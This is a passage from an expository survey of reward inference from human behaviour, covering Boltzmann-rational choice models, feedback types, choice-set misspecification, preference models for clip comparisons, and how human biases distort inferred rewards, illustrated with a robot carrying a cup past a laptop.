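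Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for road navigation, where the data are noisy, and also used it to infer a driver's destination from part of a trip. The basic formula suits situations where the person fully controls what happens. When chance plays a part, the person can't choose a whole trajectory, and *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to cover this. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that these early methods also relied on hand-selected features.

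Researchers still use the exponential rule on robots. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) had a robot arm watch one to three demonstrations and infer a short program describing what the person was trying to do. To score a candidate program, they multiply the probability that the person would choose a certain plan by the probability of the observed motion given that plan, which falls exponentially with the motion's cost. Compared with planners that used a vision-language model without this kind of inference, the success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration and 28 points higher with three. The baselines also lacked other parts of the system, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the exponential rule.

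### Near-identical options

Whether the model treats a person as choosing individual actions or whole trajectories can change the prediction a lot. For example, there might be one route round the left side of an obstacle and three almost identical routes round the right, all equally good. If the person first decides between left and right, the action-level model gives left a probability of one half. The trajectory-level model gives it one quarter, because each of the four routes is a separate option.

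Bobu and colleagues argue that one quarter is wrong, since adding two copies of a route shouldn't make people abandon the alternative. The error carries over to inference. If a person faced with these four routes goes left half the time, a robot using the trajectory-level model has to explain why left does so well against three competitors. It solves

$$\frac{e^{\beta\Delta}}{e^{\beta\Delta}+3} = \frac12$$

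and concludes that the person values left by $\Delta = \ln 3/\beta$ more, although there is no such preference. At $\beta$ = 1 this comes to 1.1 points, more than the whole difference between the cup's two routes.

In the random utility derivation, the 1.1 comes from giving each of the three right-hand routes an independent noise term. The largest of three independent Gumbel terms is also a Gumbel term, shifted upwards by $\ln 3/\beta$. But someone who misjudges one of these routes will surely misjudge the other two in the same way, so the errors aren't independent.

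This problem arises constantly with real robot arms, because their possible trajectories form a continuum. A path through open space has countless similar alternatives, while one that squeezes between two obstacles has few. Bobu and colleagues show that the standard model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few.

Their correction, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

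$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\xi')\,d\xi'}$$

The similarity $s$ is largest for trajectories with the same features and decreases as their features become more different. An automatic procedure sets how quickly it decreases. In the example, the left route keeps a weight of 1 and the three right routes get about a third each, which restores the even split.

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction in an online study with 77 people. A control group of 40 saw one good route on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% of them chose left. The other 37 saw the same picture with two more routes on the right that were similar to the existing one. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted that 23% of them would choose left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann-rational prediction but not from that of LESS.

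This is fairly good evidence that people don't treat similar routes as separate options, but the groups were small. If the true share in the control condition were 60%, which is at the high end of the range consistent with a sample of 40, the standard model would predict 33%, and a sample of 37 is too small to reliably distinguish that from 41%. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

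It is less certain whether LESS leads to better rewards. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference worked better with the model that had generated the data, so the benefit depends on people choosing as LESS assumes. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. They had no true reward to compare the inferred reward with, so they measured how much the inferred reward varied when the robot drew a different random sample of alternative trajectories.

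With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave steadier results than the standard model for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the standard model was steadier. Bobu and colleagues suspect that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its results, which would make them consistent but not necessarily correct.

### Setting β in practice

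How much a robot learns from each choice also depends on $\beta$. One trip by the short route multiplies the odds of $w$ = 1 against $w$ = 3 by $e^\beta$, which is 1.6 for $\beta$ = 0.5 and 148 for $\beta$ = 5. Suppose that on the first trip the robot sees, the owner hurries over the laptop because the phone rang. A robot that assumes $\beta$ = 5 and began with even odds will then be almost certain that $w$ is 1. One trip by the long route would cancel that evidence exactly, but until the robot sees one, it will act on the wrong weight.

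This suggests that a low guess is safer when data are scarce, and Bajgar and colleagues found some support for that. They simulated demonstrators with four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL on each demonstrator with each of the four values of $\beta$. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly best action.

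With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. The pattern changed with more data, but slightly underestimating $\beta$ still appeared better overall than overestimating it. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated demonstrators that followed the Boltzmann-rational model exactly. QVIRL was also scored in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so the score wouldn't show mistakes like the one the cup robot made after somebody rearranged the table. Bajgar and colleagues propose that future methods infer $\beta$ together with the reward.

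A single $\beta$ may be the wrong idea anyway, since people are more reliable on some questions than on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave every comparison its own value. They worked with language models, which learn a reward from people's choices between two answers. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. Then

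$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ sets how much suspicion is too much and $k$ how sharply trust falls beyond it. With $k$ = 10 and $\theta$ = 0.5, say, a choice with $D$ = 0.1 gets a $\beta$ of 0.98 and one with $D$ = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge assesses the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps their full weight.

Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the variable $\beta$ then gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and under 2% for models trained with a fixed $\beta$. It isn't surprising that every fixed value failed, because a fixed $\beta$ mostly just rescales the reward and most of the labels were wrong.

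How well this works depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four types on which the judge was little better than chance, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge systematically scored backwards, and reversed those scores. An engineer who wanted to use the method in a robot would need a similar set of human choices already known to be mistakes.

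## Comparisons, corrections and other feedback as evidence of reward

So far the laptop's owner has carried the cup while the robot watched. People also show robots what they want by picking the better of two clips, pushing the robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover all of these. It treats each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, which the person may never have consciously listed.

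### One formula for many kinds of feedback

To use the formula, an engineer has to specify the choice set $C$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The robot needs the grounding function because a reward function can score a trajectory but can't score a shove or the press of a button. The probability of an option $c$ is then the Boltzmann-rational one:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

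Here $r(\psi(c))$ is the return of the behaviour that $c$ stands for. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average return. Jeon and colleagues fill in the two parts like this:

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
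| Push | Every push the person could have given, including none | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the point the push moved it to |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still until time runs out. Leaving it: the planned path |

A demonstration counts as a preference for one trajectory over all the others, so the robot can learn from it about any way in which they differ. A comparison covers only two trajectories, so the robot can learn only about the differences between those two. If the owner prefers the 6 s route to a 9 s detour, and both avoid the laptop, the robot learns nothing about $w$.

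Now suppose the arm sets off along the short route and the owner pushes it sideways. The grounding function keeps both ends of the path fixed and spreads the push smoothly along the rest. In a simple version, a 10 cm push at the halfway point shifts the path by 5 cm a quarter of the way along. Say that this push takes the cup clear of the laptop and makes the trip 5 s long, while a 20 cm push would have made it 7 s. The three options (no push, 10 cm and 20 cm) then score −4 − $w$, −5 and −7. At $\beta$ = 1, the owner picks the 10 cm push with probability 79% if $w$ = 3 and 47% if $w$ = 1, so the push multiplies the odds of 3 against 1 by 1.7. Most earlier work on pushes changed the robot's path but left its reward alone, in which case the arm would head for the laptop again the next morning. (The inference assumes that the owner pushed because of something the robot measures.)

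What a robot infers from being switched off depends heavily on the grounding. Suppose the task has a limit of 20 s, and a cup that never arrives counts as taking all 20. If the owner switches the arm off, the robot compares −20 with −4 − $w$ and concludes that $w$ is probably above 16. But perhaps the owner switched it off after one second and then carried the cup round the long way by hand. That trip takes 7 s in all, and choosing it over the short route implies only that $w$ is at least 3. The robot's lower bound on $w$ would be about five times too high because it misunderstood what the owner expected to happen next.

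Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to less obvious evidence. If a carpet on the quickest route to a door shows no sign of being walked on, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have picked a different instruction. Even an engineer's hand-written reward function can count as a choice among the reward functions they might have written, based on the behavior each would produce in the training environments.

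The robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind. One demonstration of the long route multiplies the odds of $w$ = 3 against $w$ = 1 by 2.7, and the demonstration and the push together multiply them by 4.6. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, which is doubtful if the owner pushed the arm and then switched it off in the same moment of panic.

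A robot can also ask for whichever kind of feedback it calculates would most reduce its uncertainty. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. When the person chooses the kind of feedback, that choice, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice, is also evidence of what they want. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably thinks the whole plan is bad.

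### When the robot has the wrong choice set

When a person compares options on a screen, the engineer knows the choice set, meaning the options the person chose from, but for a demonstration the engineer has to guess it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

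If a person chooses something outside the choice set that the robot assumed, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and switch to a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues studied errors that the robot can't detect this way, because the person's choice is in both the real set and the assumed one. They sorted these errors by whether the best option was really available to the person, and by how the two sets overlap.

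They then measured the loss from assuming the wrong choice set in four simulated grids, each with patches of lava and a goal in the far corner. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot inferred a reward using a different set. The loss is how much less true return the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. Each mean comes from 24 trials, and reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

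| Class | Options the robot assumes | Best option available to the person? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the person's and some extra | No | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, the errors were harmless on average. A negative loss means that the wrong choice set helped. This can happen because one demonstration leaves even a correctly informed robot uncertain, and an error may by chance move its estimate closer to the truth.

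Freedman and colleagues prove why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other. Suppose the person would choose the same thing from either of two choice sets, X and Y. If X is the real set and the robot assumes Y, the loss is the return from inference with X minus the return from inference with Y. Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the loss, so the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. But a given robot has only one arrangement, and individual losses in A1 and A2 varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

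The cup gives an example of B2. Suppose a chair blocks the long route for the owner, who reluctantly takes the short one. A robot that didn't notice the chair will conclude that $w$ is probably below 2. Freedman and colleagues built a similar case around a plausible human bias. Their simulated person considered only demonstrations that end at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava and stops elsewhere. The robot lost 0.67 points as a result.

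In B3 the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the owner can choose only between two clumsy routes over the laptop, one taking 7 s and the other 9 s, and picks the 7 s one. The robot doesn't know about the 9 s route and assumes the owner could have taken either of the usual two. The owner's choice is the worst in the robot's set, since it is slower than both alternatives and still crosses the laptop. The robot's best explanation is that the owner likes having the cup over the laptop. This can't happen in B2 if the person had at least two options of different value, because the robot's set includes the worse option that the person turned down.

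The median loss was zero in every class, so the high mean for B3 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. With only 24 trials, the mean is very uncertain. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, because this makes B3 less likely. That seems sensible as protection against the worst case, but it doesn't help in the peanuts example, where the robot's mistake was to include an option that the shopper had overlooked. Adding many near-identical trajectories would also cause the distortion that Bobu and colleagues found in the standard model.

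### Two models of how people compare clips

Comparisons avoid most of this trouble because the person sees both options. The difficulty is knowing what they are comparing. Researchers usually show people two segments, short clips of a few steps each, and nearly all of them assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of rewards along it. With two options, the Boltzmann-rational formula becomes a logistic function of the difference:

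$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the two partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this leaves out something people care about. (Knox also led the study of driving rewards.) Their rival model uses segment regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour:

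$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is the return lost by taking action $a_t$ instead of the best action available. The probability of preferring $\sigma_1$ is the same logistic function, applied to the regret of $\sigma_2$ minus the regret of $\sigma_1$. If actions have certain outcomes, the sum simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\Sigma + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

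so the model takes account of where a segment starts and ends as well as what happens in between.

Suppose a robot is ten steps from a goal and every step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps away. Both partial returns are −3, so the partial return model predicts that people will split 50/50. After three steps towards the goal, seven remain, and the regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. After three steps away, 13 remain, and the regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. At $\beta$ = 1, the regret model predicts that 99.8% of people will prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

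The models can also make opposite predictions. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty by the time the clips end.

The partial-return and regret models also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but if buying it was a bad bet, the purchase still has positive regret. The models agree when two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The choice of model therefore doesn't affect comparisons of the cup's two complete routes, but it matters for clips that stop partway.

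### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether a learner with unlimited data could find the right policy, even if people followed the assumed model exactly. They proved that it could under the regret model:

1. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. People who follow the model therefore rank the optimal segments above all the others.
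3. With answers about every possible pair, the learner can find this top group. The actions in it are exactly the optimal actions in each state.
4. Any reward function that reproduces all the answers must produce the same top group, and so the same optimal policies.

The proof holds whether or not the answers contain mistakes. It guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies in the environment where people gave their answers, which is a weaker result than recovering the reward itself.

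The partial return model has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three ways it fails. One arises when people never make mistakes. Suppose a robot can either take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The robot should gamble only if the prize exceeds 10. But people who follow the model will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their rankings don't determine whether the robot should gamble. Noisy answers would help, since the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the prize.

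Noise doesn't help with the next failure. If every step earns an extra 2 points, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But in the example with the goal, the reward per step goes from −1 to +1, and the best policy becomes wandering forever without reaching the goal. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, this problem made the partial return model perform catastrophically until they added a workaround. It affects any task whose length depends on what the robot does.

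The last failure occurs when segments are only one step long. The discount factor then has no effect on partial return, so the answers can't show how much the person cares about future reward.

### Testing the models on people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and there are also coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught people the rewards so that they would have a known reward function to test against. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

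They scored each model by the probability it gave to answers it hadn't seen. The average loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability, was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50%. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts an individual answer well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, in both of the groups with enough data to test.

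The researchers then used each model to learn a reward from the answers and trained a policy on that reward. With roughly 180 answers or more, both models always produced a policy that scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached that level more often. In 100 simulated delivery grids, where each model learned from answers it had generated itself, the regret model did better at every amount of data.

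If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers solely to help that model. Without them, its policy was worse than random. But the evidence comes from one small game whose rewards people had just learned. The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and the researchers deliberately made that difficult. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best route was hard to work out from most positions. The assumption may fail more badly when people judge a task they don't know how to do. The model also requires the learner to estimate the best achievable return for every reward function it considers. The researchers did this by computing feature totals for a fixed collection of policies in advance, and they acknowledge that choosing those policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

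*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people judge a segment by how things would go under the policy they are evaluating. They would then need to understand that policy's consequences but wouldn't need to know the best policy. The choice of preference model also affects experiments that simulate human answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated answers that take account of a segment's start and end, on the grounds that labels based on partial return don't match human judgements.

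An engineer might keep the simpler model anyway. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that if people answer according to regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learned "reward" is approximately the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, and maximising it still gives an optimal policy. In the corridor example, this function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, which works as long as the goal stays where it is. If somebody moves the goal to the other end, the robot still loses 2 points for every step in what is now the right direction, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would need no change. The error therefore removes one of the main reasons for learning a reward, which is that it can be reused when the environment changes.

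### Training people to fit the model

Instead of fitting a model to people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used the delivery game again and tried three approaches:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This requires knowing the reward already, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
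- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and to choose by it, with practice and feedback. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

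The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the target rule.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Segment regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Segment regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching it, then changing games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
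| | Segment regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Segment regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying or teaching a rule clearly changed people's answers, while rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. Even in the control groups, which nobody had steered, answers agreed with regret more often than with partial return in all four experiments, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This left less room for improvement in the groups that learned about regret.

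Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the regret rule and then a new game tired participants. They found it harder to focus than the partial return group did, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 means very difficult.

The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10, each of whom judged about 50 pairs. The significance tests treat each answer as independent, but one person's answers are surely related, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. The researchers also replaced participants who failed a comprehension test. In the teaching experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

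With most of the interventions, policies trained on the learned rewards were also near-optimal more often. The exception was teaching people to follow partial return. They followed the rule, but the partial return model still learned poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem with adding a constant to the reward at every step. To overcome that problem, the learner needs pairs in which one clip ends early, and the randomly chosen clips included too few. Adding 50 artificial answers about such pairs improved the results. Teaching people to follow a preference model therefore doesn't remove the model's own weaknesses.

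### Does the training change what people want?

An experimenter who tells people how to answer may no longer be measuring their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's reward function alone and change only how the person turns it into answers. They also considered whether the training simply taught people the game's rewards better. If it had, one group's answers should have fitted both models best, but no group's did.

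But this evidence comes from people working with rewards the researchers had given them, so it can't show whether someone's own wishes about a laptop would survive the same training. Participants who learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who learned regret. Many in the partial-return group were apparently applying a rule they only partly believed in. That may be acceptable if the learner's model assumes the rule they applied, since it will then interpret their answers correctly. If the training doesn't fully work, the learner will misinterpret the answers that still follow the person's own judgement.

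Wording can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge the clips by their outcomes. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats such answers as survey measurements, which depend partly on how the question is asked, and other work in which people changed their answers because they knew a machine would learn from them.

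Making people follow partial return can also discard information. Suppose one clip shows the arm heading for the laptop and another shows it turning aside, and both end before the cup gets there. The owner knows which they prefer, but someone trained to compare the scores so far has to call it a tie. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answers, since a robot can learn from one kind that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from the other that buying the ticket was a mistake.

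## Systematic bias in human behaviour

The Boltzmann-rational model treats mistakes as noise that averages out over many choices. An owner with $w$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 1 takes the long route on 73% of mornings. After 100 mornings, a robot given $\beta$ can estimate that $w$ is between roughly 2.6 and 3.4, and after 10,000 mornings, between 2.96 and 3.04.

Now suppose the owner believes that the long route takes 7.5 s, when it takes 6. The owner compares −7.5 with −7 and takes the long route on only 38% of mornings. The robot uses the true time, so it infers $w$ = 1.5. More data narrow the robot's range around this wrong value, from 1.1–1.9 after 100 mornings to 1.46–1.54 after 10,000.

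*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A robot that treats human errors as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A robot that attributed the student's behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

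A model can also predict behaviour well and still get the preferences wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke and wrongly infer that they want to continue.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

To describe a bias precisely, researchers start from a calculation that a perfectly rational planner could use. The planner begins with a guess at the value of every state and improves it by repeating the Bellman update:

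$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) produce a catalogue of biases by changing one part at a time of the formula for updating a state's value. The formula sets the new value to the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes.

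| Bias | Part that changes | Effect on the person's planning |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | Considers the likeliest outcome almost certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Transition probabilities | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Reward | Is less sensitive to large amounts, and can weigh losses more than gains |
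| Extremal bias | The sum | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Short horizon | Number of updates | Ignores everything more than $h$ steps away |
| Myopic discounting | $\gamma$ | Discounts future rewards too heavily |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The form of discounting | Discounts short delays steeply and adds little for longer ones |

For optimism, Chan and colleagues replace the true probabilities with

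$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\omega[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')]}$$

where a positive $\omega$ makes good outcomes seem likelier and a negative one makes them seem less likely. Suppose a 4 s path skirts the laptop, but the cup drifts over the keyboard 80% of the time. With $w$ = 3 this path is worth −6.4 on average, so a rational owner takes the long route at −6. An optimist with $\omega$ = 1 multiplies the odds of the good outcome by $e^3$, or about 20, and puts the chance of drifting at only 17%. The path then seems to be worth −4.5, and the optimist takes it. A robot that assumes the owner is rational concludes that $w$ is at most 2.5.

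Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. In the version that Evans and colleagues use, a reward $d$ steps away keeps a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its worth, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. If $d$ counts days and $k$ = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) beats $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23), so the person plans to wait and then takes the $100 when the day comes. With ordinary discounting, one day's delay always costs the same fraction, and the preference never reverses.

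### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues studied how much each bias interferes with reward inference. They simulated people because researchers cannot instruct a volunteer to be pessimistic but not short-sighted, and because a real person's true reward is unknown.

Their first test used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three states gave a reward, each at one of four levels, which makes 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person produced 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, and the robot used Bayes' theorem to compute the exact probability of each reward function. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that gives all 64 equal probability scores 4.16.

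When the robot knew the exact bias and saw 30 steps, it learned better from biased people than from perfectly rational ones for every type of bias except prospect bias, if each bias was at its best strength. Strong optimism helped most. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

A person's bias can help a robot infer their reward function. Consider someone crossing a frozen lake, represented by a 5 × 5 grid, where each move slips sideways 20% of the time. They lose 10 points if they fall into a hole, and each of two exits is worth between 0 and 4 points. Suppose the distant exit is worth 4 and the nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person detours round the hole to the distant exit in both cases, so the robot can't learn the nearer exit's value. Someone who plans only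 five steps ahead heads for the nearer exit if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a robot that knows about the five-step horizon can tell the two rewards apart.

If the robot assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it misinterprets short-sighted behaviour. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer exit because no other reward is within that range. A Boltzmann-rational person would probably do this only if the reward at the nearer exit were almost as large as the reward at the distant one, so the robot infers that it is.

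Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two slower ones. The robot tried to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of the weight, and the robot's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a blind guess. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the loss fell to 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the true weight. A second inference method also recovered better rewards from the short-sighted drivers, although the researchers started its search at the true weights.

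Rational behaviour depends only on which option is best. If one option pays 0 and another pays some positive whole number $\theta$, a rational person always takes the second, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational person errs with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so a robot that knew their full policy could work out $\theta$ exactly. Learning the policy from observation may take a long time, however, because errors can be rare. At $\beta = 1$, the error rate is about one in 22,000 for $\theta = 10$ and one in 60,000 for $\theta = 11$.

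### When the robot mistakes bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the robot assume that every simulated person was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta$ = 10. The resulting loss was far larger than any difference in loss between biases that the robot modelled correctly. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. The same thing happened in the driving simulation.

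Log loss exaggerates this harm somewhat, since it grows without limit as the robot becomes confident in a wrong answer, even if the wrong reward would lead to sensible actions. (How much return a given bias can cost is a separate calculation.)

A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage from ignoring it. In many cases, a robot given the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing a short horizon with myopic discounting was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness. But the robot needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than it would from a rational one. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might train themselves to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, though their study did not test this.

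### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's biases and preferences together. In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café. She passes up a nearby donut shop but goes into another branch of the same shop on her way. Without a bias, she would have either gone to the nearer branch for a donut or kept walking to the café.

Hyperbolic discounting explains her route. Suppose $k$ = 1 and a donut is worth 6. The nearer branch is 8 steps from where she starts, the second is 10 and the café is 13. At the start, the donut feels worth 6/9 to her and a café meal worth $C$ feels worth $C$/14, so she heads for the café if $C$ is above 9.3. At the door of the second branch, the donut feels worth 6 and the meal $C$/4, so she goes in if $C$ is below 24. The robot can infer that she values the meal more than the donut, but less than four times as much.

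Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the second branch.

The researchers wrote a program that computes the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, given a person's route. They gave it three trips by one person, two of which ended at the donut shop and one at the café after a detour. The program calculated a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. When hyperbolic discounting is left out of the program, the more likely preference is the donut shop, which the person chose more often.

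Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. This is weak support, because with one answer per person the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses.

When people knew nothing about Alice's tastes, they were more likely to explain her route by a false belief or a preference for the second branch than by temptation. For example, she might not have known that the nearer branch was open. People can also have false beliefs about how their actions work. If the owner steers the robot arm with a joystick and expects it to stop as soon as they let go, the cup will coast over the laptop. A robot that assumes the owner understands how the arm moves will conclude that they don't mind the cup being over the laptop.

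Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from tasks whose reward the robot already knows:

1. The person attempts several known tasks, such as bringing the arm to a marked spot.
2. The robot looks for the dynamics $T$ under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. It computes the Q-values in the usual way, but from the outcomes the person expects instead of the real ones.
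3. On a new task, the robot keeps $T$ fixed and infers the reward.

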